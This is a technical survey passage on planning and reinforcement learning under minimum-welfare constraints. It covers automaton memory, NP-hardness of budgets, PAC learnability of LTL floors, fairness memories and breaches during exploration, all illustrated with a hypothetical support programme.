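A running total takes only a few bytes to store, but planning with it can take a lot of computation because the agent needs a good action for every combination of world state and memory that could arise. With 100 world states and a total from 0 to 1,000, there are 100 × 1,001 = 100,100 combinations, which an ordinary computer can handle. Other kinds of memory grow much faster, so the designer often has to approximate. An approximate memory can signal a breach that hasn't happened or miss one that has, and the designer should know which of these errors to expect.

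### How the states multiply

Each extra person multiplies the number of combinations. The support programme has eleven welfare levels, so ten people have 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, combinations of welfare levels. If each person also has a surplus with 35 possible values, as in the twelve-month machine for the running-surplus floor, there are about 7 × 10²⁵ combinations.

Sometimes the planner can avoid this without any loss. If nothing connects the ten people, it can solve ten separate problems with 385 pairs each. A shared budget connects them, since supporting Ana may leave nothing for Ben. Even then, if everyone responds to support in the same way and the standard treats them alike, the planner only needs to know how many people are at each level. That reduces the 26 billion combinations of welfare levels to 184,756.

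Temporal logic formulas for floors usually compile into small automata. "Recover within k months" needs only k + 2 states. But in the worst case, the number of states in the smallest deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For example, a standard might require the pattern of low and ok months in the final half-year to match the pattern in some earlier half-year. A formula can state this with one short clause for each of the six months. But there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, and until the final half-year begins, the automaton's state has to record which of them have occurred. That takes at least 2⁶⁴ states, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

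The number of combined states also grows exponentially with the number of norms, but it may be far lower than the product of the automata's sizes if the norms depend on the same facts. For example, multiplying the sizes of the automata for "never three low months running" (4 states) and "at most two in any twelve" (67 states) gives 268 states. But any record that satisfies the twelve-month rule also satisfies the other, so 67 are enough. Software that merges equivalent states will remove the redundant ones.

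### Why totals can be hard to plan with

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

McMahan and Zhu prove that planning under an anytime constraint is NP-hard by showing that it includes the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of various weights and values to maximise the total value in a bag of limited capacity. The matching decision process has a single state and one step for each item. Taking an item earns its value as reward and uses up its weight from a budget equal to the bag's capacity, so an optimal policy within the budget solves the knapsack problem.

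Keeping the added memory small is hard because many different totals can arise. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one action earns nothing and the other earns 2⁻ʰ at step h. Every sequence of choices then has its own total, so 20 steps produce over a million totals. If the second action always earned 1, there would be only 21.

The support programme is like the easy case. Each month changes the surplus by a whole number from −3 to 7, so at most 121 totals are possible after twelve months. For H steps, d budgets and costs with k binary digits of precision, McMahan and Zhu bound the number of totals by

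Hᵈ · 2⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ᵈ

One more digit doubles this bound with one budget and quadruples it with two. Exact planning takes polynomial time if the number of budgets is fixed and the costs can be written with few digits.

McMahan and Zhu show that with two budgets, even finding a compliant policy is NP-hard. Suppose each month offers an optional project with its own cost and output. The programme must never spend more than 100 in total, and it must deliver 60 units of output by the end. Finding a plan that meets both requirements amounts to working out whether a bag with a capacity of 100 can hold items worth 60. Accepting a worse plan doesn't help the designer, because finding any compliant plan is already hard.

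For problems with a single budget, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) uses the added state variable to track the value the agent still has to deliver, and the agent minimises the cost of delivering it. The planner then picks the highest value whose cost fits the budget. Because this method rounds only values and leaves costs exact, the policy complies fully and loses only a little output, which is usually the better trade-off for a welfare floor.

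That method doesn't cover two budgets or a limit on the chance of a breach. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covers both in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the designer accepts small overruns. For a chance limit, the policy may exceed both the budget and the permitted probability by a small amount ε. The running time grows exponentially with the number of constraints, and a separate limit for each of ten people counts as ten constraints.

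The 2025 method gives the agent a risk allowance to divide among possible futures. Suppose someone is at welfare 2 after one low month, the rule forbids three low months in a row, and the permitted risk of a breach is 10 per cent. Support fails with probability 0.2, and the risk of a breach is then at least 20 per cent, so this branch uses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percentage points of the allowance. The other 6 points go to the branch where support works, which has probability 0.8, so the agent can accept a later risk of up to 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 per cent there. The remaining allowance becomes part of the state, as a running total does.

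### The odds of staying within a budget

In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) ask whether some policy keeps the total cost within a budget with at least a given probability, such as 0.85. Costs are non-negative whole numbers, so their results apply to caps on the number of bad months or on total shortfall, but not to a surplus that good months restore.

If the process can never return to an earlier state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP. If the process can return, the problem is EXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists, whether or not P = NP. Even with a fixed plan, checking the probability is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

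These results depend on budgets with many digits. The planner can stop counting once the total exceeds the budget, so its running time is polynomial in the budget's value. A cap of six low months needs eight values (0 to 6, and "over"), which makes 88 combinations with the eleven welfare levels. A spending cap of £1 million needs about 100 million values if the programme counts in pence, but 1,002 if it counts in thousands of pounds.

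Haase and Kiefer also consider the reverse question of how small a budget can be and still suffice with a given probability. A planner can answer it by repeatedly halving the range of possible budgets. A designer who doesn't yet know how many low months to allow could use this to see what the programme can achieve.

### A balance that must never go negative

Computer scientists call the running-surplus floor without an end date an energy objective, by analogy with a battery that must not run out. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) point out in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* that meeting it with probability one is equivalent to meeting it against an opponent who chooses every random outcome. Any breach the opponent could cause would occur after finitely many steps, so it also has positive probability when the outcomes are random.

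In the support programme, the opponent would make every attempt at support fail. Someone at welfare 2 would stay there and lose a point of surplus each month, so no opening credit would be large enough. Someone at 3 or above needs no credit, as long as the programme never spends elsewhere while that person is at 3.

The problem is in both NP and coNP, so yes and no answers both have short proofs that can be checked quickly. In 2011 nobody knew a polynomial-time method, but the known methods take time that grows with the size of the largest number. *MDPs with Energy-Parity Objectives* (Mayr, Schewe and colleagues, 2017) gives a bound that grows linearly with that number. This growth is not an obstacle here because the surplus changes by at most 7 in a month.

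A second requirement can make the memory much larger. Chatterjee and Doyen had claimed that finite memory is enough to combine an energy objective with any condition about which states recur for ever. Mayr and colleagues found a simple counterexample, in which the agent has a fallback that protects its balance but may use it only finitely many times. The agent should use the fallback only when the balance is 0. Because the balance tends to grow, the agent will then, with probability one, need the fallback only finitely often. An agent that remembers the balance only up to a cap can't tell a large reserve from one just at the cap, so it either keeps using the fallback for ever or stops and risks running out.

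Finite memory is again enough if the store is finite, like a rechargeable battery or a surplus with a limit on how much a person can carry over.

Dantam and Mayr (2024), in *Finite-memory Strategies for Almost-sure Energy-MeanPayoff Objectives in MDPs*, combine the energy objective with a positive long-run average of some other reward, such as output. The agent can meet both objectives while remembering its balance only up to a cap, even if the store itself has no cap. It normally pursues output, and switches to a rescue phase when its remembered balance gets close to 0. Because it forgets any reserve above the cap, it sometimes switches unnecessarily, but with a high enough cap this happens too rarely to stop the average from being positive. The cap may have to be very high, because the memory required can grow exponentially with the written length of the transition probabilities, even in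 a process with five states.

### When more memory makes planning easier

By contrast, if a limit on expected cost applies only to the cost expected at the start, linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time, as long as the policy may randomise. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study a stronger version, in which the expected future cost must stay within a limit after every possible history. For example, a programme might be required to keep the expected number of low months ahead small, however the past year went.

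Suppose equal numbers of people arrive from two clinics and then reach the same state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The standard allows no later cost for people from the first clinic and a later cost of 1 for people from the second. An agent that sees only the current state must always decline the action, but an agent that remembers the clinic can take it for people from the second clinic, who are half of the total.

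Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard if the policy may use only the current state. If the policy may also use the history, a polynomial-time method finds a near-optimal one that exceeds each limit by at most a chosen amount. Instead of the history, this policy stores its remaining reward and cost targets, two numbers that it updates after each step.

Planning for many people can be hard even when every number in the problem is small, because each person adds a separate process. *Minimizing Cost Rather Than Maximizing Reward in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) considers a planner that must reach a fixed total reward across many processes at the lowest cost. Each process keeps changing whether or not the planner acts on it, as people's welfare does. Finding even an approximate solution is PSPACE-hard.

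| Reading of the threshold | Difficulty of planning | What drives it | What stays manageable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every-month floor, consecutive-month limit or recovery deadline | Polynomial in the number of combined states | People and norms | One person and a few norms |
| Running surplus or cost cap with an end date, for certain | NP-hard | Long numbers | Short numbers, or slightly less output |
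| Two such budgets | NP-hard even to find a compliant policy | Competing budgets | Short numbers, or small overruns |
| Running surplus with no end date, for certain | In NP and coNP | The largest monthly change | Small monthly changes |
| Chance limit on a total cost | PSPACE-complete or EXP-complete | Long numbers | Small budgets, or small overruns |
| Expected total from the start | Polynomial | No obstacle unless randomising is forbidden | Policies that randomise |
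| Expected future cost after every history | NP-hard for policies without memory | The ban on memory | Near-optimal policies with memory |
| Fixed total across many processes at least cost | PSPACE-hard even to approximate | The number of processes | Separate thresholds and budgets |

### Tracking many people over time

Alamdari and colleagues describe a fairness standard by three choices: how to measure each person's standing after a given history, how to combine the measurements across people and time, and when to take them. Besides the long-term, periodic and anytime versions described earlier, they define bounded fairness, in which an event, such as the delivery of another million vaccines, triggers the measurement. Each version can apply to a minimum level as well as to equality. A quarterly check adds little memory, because the agent needs only a counter that cycles through three months.

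A sum of monthly headcounts doesn't show how long any one person stays below 3, so a standard that limits that time needs a separate record for each person.

Alamdari and colleagues also prove that finite memory is enough under the same condition that applies to reward machines, but finite memory cannot hold an unlimited tally of benefits received.

Their main experiment simulates a shop that bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and the doughnut is wasted if the server picks someone who is absent. The reward favours even shares. Keeping a tally of doughnuts for each customer gives about 97 million possible combinations. The researchers compared agents that stored the full tallies, only each tally's difference from the lowest, or tallies that reset to zero whenever all were equal. Another agent had a recurrent network instead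 of a designed memory.

The best agent stored the full tallies and reused each experience by working out what would have happened with other tallies. The recurrent network did better than some of the designed memories and learned sooner not to waste doughnuts. The agent that reused experience also did best in a smaller version with three customers and twelve steps.

A minimum standard can need far less memory than equality. If the standard is "at least three doughnuts each", each of the five tallies can stop at 3, which leaves 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations instead of 97 million. This loses no relevant information, because nobody can fall back below three. Storing only the differences between tallies would not work for a minimum standard, because five people with no doughnuts would look the same as five people with ten each.

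In the second experiment, a bank lent to two groups of two people over 40 steps. The reward penalised any difference in the number of loans between the groups, and the bank also had to make a 10 per cent profit. Every method met the profit target, and the agent that reused experience again had the fairest record. But the memory held only group figures, so one person could receive all of a group's loans without affecting the score. To enforce a minimum for each person, the memory would need a separate tally for each one.

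### Letting the past fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory that fades. Instead of adding up everything a person has received, the agent updates

zₜ = γₚ · zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where uₜ is this month's benefit and γₚ is a discount factor for the past. With γₚ = 0.9, a month's influence halves after about 6.6 months, and with γₚ = 0.99 after about 69.

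If a benefit is worth at most 10 a month, a full total can reach 1,200 after ten years and keeps growing, whereas the faded total z with γₚ = 0.9 never exceeds 100. The designer still has to round z because it can take very many fractional values, but 100 intervals of width 1 are enough for a programme of any length. Memory still grows with the number of people, and ten people have 100¹⁰ combinations of intervals.

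Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten people competing for two items at each step, where two of the people consistently had more to gain. Agents that kept a full total learned fair policies in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they did no better than agents without memory, while agents with fading memory still learned. The fading-memory agents needed γₚ = 0.99 when the reward depended on the worst-off person, which is closer to a floor, but only 0.9 when it depended on everyone's share. The full-total agents received raw totals that grew throughout each episode. Rescaling these to a fixed range might have helped, so the failure doesn't show that an agent can't learn from an exact memory.

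The proposal is harder to defend when someone's claim rests on old deprivation. Suppose the memory adds up each person's monthly shortfall below 3, and one person spends two years at welfare 0. Without discounting, the total is 72. With γₚ = 0.9, the remembered shortfall is 27.6 at the end of those two years and 2.2 after two more years at 3 or above. A new month at 0 adds 3, so the programme would give the first person's two years at 0 less weight than someone else's single month at 0, even if nobody had ever compensated the first person.

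Kumar and Yeoh appeal to research showing that people give distant events less weight and forgive old wrongs more readily. Evidence about how people judge does not establish that a claim to compensation expires. On a view like Davies's momentary threshold, forgetting does little harm, because priority depends on present need. On a lifetime view, it can erase a valid claim. Kumar and Yeoh say that full recall is especially relevant to healthcare and education funding, where past disparities matter. An agent that plans ahead may also learn to delay compensation, because the recorded debt shrinks by itself.

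Their case against full recall is that Alice may take part alone for ten steps before Bob joins. An agent that equalises totals then gives Bob nearly everything until he catches up, which seems unfair to Alice. This happens because Bob's absence is counted as deprivation. If shortfalls are recorded only from enrolment, Bob starts with no debt to recover, and nobody's real hardship has to be erased from the record. If Bob was in need before he enrolled, the designer must decide whether that counts. To keep the record finite, the designer can cap the debt and reduce it only when the programme provides compensation.

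### False alarms and missed breaches

Rounding shortfalls down leads to missed breaches. Suppose the memory rounds each month's welfare shortfall down to a multiple of 0.5. Twelve months with a shortfall of 0.4 then add up to 0 instead of 4.8. McMahan and Zhu use a rounding unit of ε/H, which limits the overrun after H steps to at most ε. Rounding up can instead report a breach that never happened, because the same twelve months count as 6 and exceed a cap of 5.

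A designer can also round down and reduce the budget by ε, which guarantees compliance but may lower output. In McMahan and Zhu's tests on random knapsack problems, the reduction made little difference. In the earlier two-step example, however, the first step may use the whole budget of 1 whatever the agent does, so reducing the budget to 0.99 would leave no compliant policy.

Capping a surplus causes false alarms. After five months at welfare 10, a person has a surplus of 35. If welfare then falls to 0, the surplus lasts eleven months, but a memory capped at 20 falsely signals a breach in the seventh month. If the agent treats reaching the cap as proof of permanent safety and stops making rescues, the cap causes missed breaches instead. Dantam and Mayr describe an earlier method that treats the cap this way and accepts a small chance of failure.

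Shortening a rule's window reduces the number of states it needs, but can make the rule too lax or too strict. "At most two low months in any twelve" needs 66 live states. "At most two in any six" needs 15, but it allows low months at 1, 5 and 9, which breach the twelve-month rule. "At most one in any six" needs six states and prevents every breach of the twelve-month rule, but it also forbids two low months in a row, which the twelve-month rule allows.

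The effect of fading depends on what the memory records. A fading surplus can signal a breach of a running-surplus floor too early, but it can't miss the first breach, because the true balance is 0 or more until then and fading only makes the remembered balance smaller. For example, after one month at 10 and then steady welfare of 2, the true surplus falls below 0 in the eighth low month, but with γₚ = 0.9 the remembered surplus does so in the sixth. A fading record of shortfalls can miss breaches altogether. With the same γₚ, a steady shortfall of 1 never brings the remembered total above 10, so a cap of 10 would let the person stay at 2 for ever.

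| Way to save memory | Usual error |
| --- | --- |
| Merge equivalent states, or count interchangeable people | None |
| Round output values but keep costs exact | None, but slightly less output |
| Round costs down | Missed breaches |
| Round costs up, or round down and reduce the budget | False alarms |
| Cap the remembered surplus | False alarms |
| Shorten the window but keep the allowance | Missed breaches |
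| Shorten the window and reduce the allowance enough | False alarms |
| Let a surplus fade | False alarms before the first breach |
| Let shortfalls fade | Missed breaches |
| Keep only group totals | Missed breaches for individuals |

For one person, a false alarm is usually the safer error because it reduces output rather than welfare. With a shared budget, false alarms can also do harm, because supporting someone wrongly flagged may leave less for someone who is really below 3. The programme can measure both kinds of error by keeping exact totals in an ordinary database, even if the agent plans with rounded totals.

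## Learning the policy from experience

Planning methods need the transition probabilities. A learning agent starts without them and has to find out by trial what its actions do. The designer needs to know how many tries are enough, but for a minimum standard with no end date, no single number is enough in every environment.

### What PAC learning promises

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the phrase "probably approximately correct" (PAC) to Leslie Valiant's work on classification. For a decision process, the designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. A PAC algorithm must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that scores within ε of the best possible. For example, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of training runs must end in a policy whose chance of meeting the standard is within one percentage point of the maximum.

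The definition also requires a limit on the number of tries. In the version Yang and colleagues use, this limit may depend on ε, δ, the standard, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL standard is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether it has been met. "At 3 or above for the next 120 months" is finitary, but "always at 3 or above" is not, because a breach can come after any number of good months. For the same reason, the recovery deadline and the limit on consecutive low months are not finitary unless the programme has an end date.

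### Two worlds that look the same

The proof uses pairs of environments that a learner can't tell apart in time. Suppose the programme can give a person a red or a blue treatment each month. In the first environment, red has a one-in-a-million chance each month of curing the person for good, and blue has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving their welfare below 3 for good. In the second environment, the effects of red and blue are swapped. In all other months, the person's welfare stays the same.

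If the standard is "never below 3", giving red for ever is certain to meet it in the first world, and giving blue for ever is certain to breach it eventually. After 100,000 tries, the learner has seen a cure or a collapse with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

In the other 90.5 per cent of cases, its data are the same in both worlds, so it can only guess. Its chance of choosing well is therefore at most about 55 per cent in at least one of the worlds.

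If p is the probability of the rare event, the number of tries N has to satisfy

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, that is 2.3 million tries if p is one in a million and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. The bound grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no number of tries fixed in advance is enough for every p. For any other standard that isn't finitary, Yang and colleagues build a similar pair of worlds around an endless path whose verdict can still change at any point.

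A fixed horizon removes the problem by making very rare events unimportant. Over 120 months, the wrong treatment causes a collapse with probability 0.00012, so a learner with ε = 0.01 can guess wrongly and still be within its permitted error. In this example, an event matters only if its monthly probability is above about 0.000084, and the bound on tries for an event of that probability is about 27,500. (In a programme with a million people, the wrong guess would still cause about 120 breaches in ten years.)

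Learning over long horizons can still take a lot of experience. For linear MDPs, a widely studied class of models, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* lists a bound that grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so going from 12 months to 120 multiplies the bound by 10,000.

The theorem also covers learners that can try any action in any state at any time, so a simulator that only returns sampled outcomes doesn't restore the guarantee. The designer has to know something about the simulator's probabilities.

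Yang and colleagues tested published learning algorithms on a two-world problem of this kind, where the aim was to eventually reach the good state. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of tries from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. In the results they show in detail, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the tries increased. Smaller values of p required many more tries to reach 90 per cent, so a designer who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies. The other algorithms and a second environment gave similar results. They call this growth in tries exponential, but they reduced p by a constant factor each time, so growth in proportion to 1/p would look the same.

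### Scores that settle early

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) later gave a test that also covers objectives outside LTL. An objective passes if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two paths with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Passing is sufficient but not necessary for PAC learning.

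Discounted reward machines pass because discounting shrinks the effect of later events. If the first breach brings a penalty of 1 and γ is 0.99, nothing after month 459 can change the score by more than 0.01. "Always at 3 or above" doesn't pass, because a first drop below 3 in month 10,000 still changes the score from 1 to 0.

The paper applies its test to three objectives from the literature, including the one that Bozkurt and colleagues use to approximate LTL. An agent can therefore learn that objective to a stated accuracy for any fixed discount factors. But this guarantee covers only the discounted objective, which can conflict with the floor, as it did for plans X and Y.

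### What the designer has to know in advance

Several kinds of prior knowledge restore a guarantee for standards without an end date. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, list three that researchers have used:

| Known in advance | How it helps | In the two-treatment example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The smallest transition probability above 0 | Shows how many tries rule out an unseen outcome | 0.000001 |
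| A mixing time, which measures how soon the process settles into its long-run behaviour | Shows how long to watch a policy | In the order of a million months |
| The expected distance to the goal, counting only runs that reach it | Shows how long a successful run takes | A million months |

The smallest transition probability is the easiest to use. In the support programme it is 0.2, the chance that support fails. A designer who knows this can rule out an outcome with 99 per cent confidence if it does not occur in 21 tries. If the smallest probability were one in a million, this would take 4.6 million tries.

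The designer can't get these figures from the agent's experience. An event that has never occurred in training may be impossible or just rare, and if the designer declares too large a minimum probability, the guarantee doesn't apply. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) makes this objection to PAC results that rest on quantities the learner can't observe. Engineers may be able to justify a minimum probability for a machine with known failure modes, but it is harder to see how anyone could justify one for everything that might happen to a person.

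*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses the expected distance in games where more than one player chooses the moves. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives the first near-optimal bounds on the number of samples needed for its class of standards when the learner can sample any state and action. It leaves to future work the case of several simultaneous constraints, which includes any programme that must meet a separate floor for each person.

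A designer with no such knowledge can accept a best-effort result. Yang and colleagues describe a method that runs for a set time, then returns a policy and the ε it can guarantee for that policy. That ε can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Guarantees in the limit

An asymptotic guarantee is weaker, because it requires only that, with probability one, the learned policies approach the best possible score as training continues indefinitely. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proved that this guarantee can be achieved for all LTL standards using average rewards.

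Two papers from 2026 directly address reachability, where the agent must maximise its chance of ever reaching a target. Other LTL standards reduce to this problem, because meeting one amounts to reaching an accepting end component. For the recovery standard, the target is the set of "clear" pairs.

Palasamudram and colleagues replace the missing knowledge with a series of guesses. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and it also uses 1/2ᵏ as its permitted error and its failure probability. In the support programme, the assumption becomes true at stage 3, when the bound is 1/8. If the least likely transition had a probability of one in a million, the assumption would become true at stage 20. Once the assumption is true, every stage has a PAC guarantee. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages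 fail. Once the permitted error is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, every successful stage returns an exactly optimal policy.

The paper gives a lower bound on this gap. For a process like the support programme, with eleven states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of one fifth, the bound guarantees optimal policies only from stage 169 onwards. The theory also requires more than 10²⁴ simulated runs for stage 3 alone if the agent explores a tenth of the time.

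In practice the algorithm did far better. On nine standard benchmarks, with practical adjustments, its policies settled at a median of stage 2. The agent's bounds on its success took much longer to tighten, and on one benchmark they began to converge only around stage 16. The agent had found an optimal policy long before it could show that the policy was optimal.

Chang and Bansal use no model of the environment. They adapt Q-learning, which keeps one estimate for each state-action pair. After each step, the agent moves the estimate for the action it took towards the best estimate in the state it reaches. In their version, reaching the target counts as 1, ending anywhere else counts as 0, and there is no discounting. With 1,000 states and two actions, the agent stores 2,000 estimates, while a full model has two million transition probabilities. On the benchmarks, one variant needed orders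 of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method.

The proof requires that the agent can't stay for ever among states where the run is still undecided. A programme with a fixed end date meets this condition if the state includes the months remaining. Without an end date, the agent can keep someone between 3 and 10 indefinitely, so the designer first has to merge such regions into single states, which requires knowing which transitions are possible.

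Neither guarantee gives a date by which the agent will have learned the right policy. The policy may still be wrong after ten years of training, and neither guarantee limits how wrong. As with the method based on average rewards, nobody can tell when the agent has used its last bad policy. If the agent is learning on real people, every breach of the minimum standard before then matters.

### Sparse rewards and reused experience

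Even where a guarantee exists, learning can be slow because a floor gives little feedback. If the only reward is a penalty for a breach, the reward is 0 in most months. In simple Q-learning, the effect of a penalty also moves back only one step per run. If a decision causes a breach five months later, the agent may need at least five such runs before the penalty affects its estimate for that decision.

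Chang and Bansal's faster variant stores each run and updates the estimates in reverse order, so the result can travel from the end of the run to the beginning in a single pass. Including the remaining budget in the agent's state also helps. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, point out that the agent can then see a breach approaching instead of learning of it only after the run. In their pendulum task with a limit on average cost, a standard algorithm had trouble converging, but with the budget in the state it kept within the limit almost throughout training.

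Counterfactual updates use each experience once for every machine state. For example, under the machine for "never three months running below 3", someone at ⟨2, u₁⟩ who receives support that fails moves to ⟨2, u₂⟩ with a reward of 0. Under the same rules, that month would have ended in a breach, with a reward of −1, if it had started from u₂. The agent can update its estimates for both starting states, so it learns about the breach without anyone experiencing it. With the twelve-month rule, one month can provide up to 66 updates.

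This works because the machine state affects the reward but not what happens to the person. If people respond less well to support after a long bad spell, the imagined months are wrong unless the state of the world includes the length of the spell. A wrong label would also corrupt all the updates at once. Counterfactual updates can't reveal an event that has never occurred, so they don't affect the two-world argument.

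Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, tested counterfactual updates with automata compiled from LTL. In one task, an agent on a slippery frozen lake had to keep returning to either of two camps and never fall into a hole. Agents with the updates reached the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. In a larger simulated office, the updates lengthened a full training run from 171 to 236 seconds but cut the time to convergence from 96.8 to 27.5 seconds.

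Shao also suggests how to set the reward and the discount factor from the number of states and the smallest transition probability. These formulas can be unreliable because they assume that certain waiting times never exceed the number of states divided by that probability. Suppose a run ends only after ten forward moves in a row, each with probability 0.5, and any failure returns it to the start. With eleven states, this limit is 22 steps, but the run lasts 2,046 steps on average. In Shao's tests, smaller rewards and a discount factor closer to 1 than necessary did no harm, while a maximum reward of 0.5 or a discount factor of 0.9 prevented the agent from finding the optimal policy.

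### Results on a current benchmark

Many recent agents learn to follow a range of LTL formulas, including ones they weren't trained on. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared five such methods on navigation and robot-arm tasks. For the three methods tested on both kinds of task, the table gives the share of runs in which a simulated robot moving among coloured zones broke a safety condition. The figures are averages over five training seeds, with 100 runs each.

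| Method | Unfamiliar tasks with an end | Tasks that repeat without end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCRL-LTL | 11% | 46% |
| DeepLTL | 13% | 34% |
| GenZ-LTL | 1% | 4% |

The repeating tasks required the robot to keep visiting two zones and never enter two others. Guo and colleagues found a marked rise in violations for most methods across these tasks. But the repeating tasks differ from the tasks that end in more than duration, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of a longer horizon.

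They attribute GenZ-LTL's lower rates to its explicit treatment of safety. It handles one subgoal at a time and treats the conditions to avoid as hard constraints, whereas the other two rely on a threshold that is difficult to set for every formula. Even so, a violation rate of 4 per cent is well short of "never", and the endless tasks were tested only on finite runs. GenZ-LTL also completed fewer tasks as the number of things to avoid increased.

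### Breaches during training

An agent that learns a minimum standard by trial and error will breach it while learning. Sootla and colleagues say that an agent without a model would almost certainly have to visit unsafe regions to learn a safe policy. It has no other way to find out which actions are dangerous.

Exploration keeps causing breaches even after the agent has found a good policy. Suppose the support programme has learned to support everyone at welfare 3, but still chooses at random a tenth of the time. It spends elsewhere in 5 per cent of the months a person is at 3, and their welfare then falls with probability 0.6. Of every 1,000 people at 3, about 30 fall below the floor each month because of exploration.

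The asymptotic guarantees make this worse because Chang and Bansal's proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the actions that cause breaches. In the standard learning model, the agent can also return to the starting state at any time. The agent can do both in a simulator but not in a real person's life.

Sootla and colleagues reduce the number of breaches by starting training with a much stricter safety budget than the real one and raising it as the agent shows that it can comply. On the pendulum task, this greatly reduced the number of runs that broke the real limit, except for an initial burst of breaches. A lower starting budget made the burst smaller but did not remove it, and the researchers see no way to remove it without further assumptions about the environment. The method also needs more training data, because the agent in effect learns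 a series of policies.

The alternatives are to give the agent a partial model of the environment, to start from a policy already known to be safe, or to train in a simulator. Training in a simulator harms nobody, but the agent learns the simulator's probabilities. If the simulator leaves out the one-in-a-million collapse, no amount of training in it will teach the agent to avoid that collapse.

A programme can also learn from records of past cases. This causes no new breaches, but the records can mislead. In Shao's example, airline ticket prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Similarly, if caseworkers gave more support to people they could see were getting worse, and the records don't show what they saw, support will appear to lower welfare. Shao's remedy requires a recorded factor that influenced the decision but had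 no other effect on the outcome, such as fuel costs in the airline example. For the support programme, this might be a budget change made for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare.

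## When a breach cannot be ruled out or standards conflict

So far, the support programme has had a safe option for anyone who starts at 3 or above. Support never lowers welfare, so always supporting people at 3 keeps them from falling below it. But real people fall ill or lose their jobs whatever a programme does. Suppose such a shock takes a person below 3 with probability 0.1 per cent each month, even under a careful plan. The chance of no breach in n months is then 0.999ⁿ, which is 98.8 per cent for a year, 36.8 per cent for 1,000 months and 0 for an unlimited future.

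Any plan with a constant monthly risk above 0 has a 0 per cent chance of never breaching the floor. An agent that maximises the probability of "always at 3 or above" therefore has no reason to prefer the careful plan to a careless one with a monthly risk of 10 per cent. Yet the careless plan has only a 28 per cent chance of getting through a year without a breach, and its first breach comes a hundred times sooner on average. The agent would even prefer a plan with a 99 per cent chance of breaching the floor at once and a 1 per cent chance of never breaching it, because 1 per cent is more than 0.

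### Ranking plans that all carry risk

A designer can replace "always" with a standard that distinguishes between such plans, but the possible replacements favour different plans. Suppose a steady plan has a 0.1 per cent risk each month of a fall below the minimum level, and each fall lasts one month. An early-risk plan has a 3 per cent risk in the first month and a 0.05 per cent risk in each later month, but each fall lasts ten months.

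| Criterion | Steady plan | Early-risk plan | Better plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of never breaching | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Chance of no breach in 12 months | 98.8% | 96.5% | Steady |
| Chance of no breach in 1,000 months | 36.8% | 58.9% | Early-risk |
| At most a 2% chance of a breach in the first year | Passes | Fails | Steady |
| Expected months until the first breach | 1,000 | 1,941 | Early-risk |
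| Expected low months in 1,000 | About 1 | About 5 | Steady |

With a finite horizon, the steady plan is more likely to avoid a breach in programmes of up to 59 months, and the early-risk plan is more likely to avoid one in longer programmes. With a probability limit, the designer also has to decide what the agent should do if no plan meets the limit.

The expected time to a breach can be calculated without setting an end date, but very long runs can dominate it. The plan with a 99 per cent chance of an immediate breach still ranks above both plans in the table, because it has some chance of never breaching the floor, which makes its expected time infinite.

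Only the count of low months reflects recovery. Over an unlimited future that count is infinite for both plans, so the designer has to discount it or use the average per month. If the floor protects a person, counting low months over the time that person is likely to need the programme avoids most of these problems.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about prohibitions that hold whatever the consequences. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody knows whether the skier is acting on purpose. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, how likely must it be that the skier is innocent before the prohibition applies?

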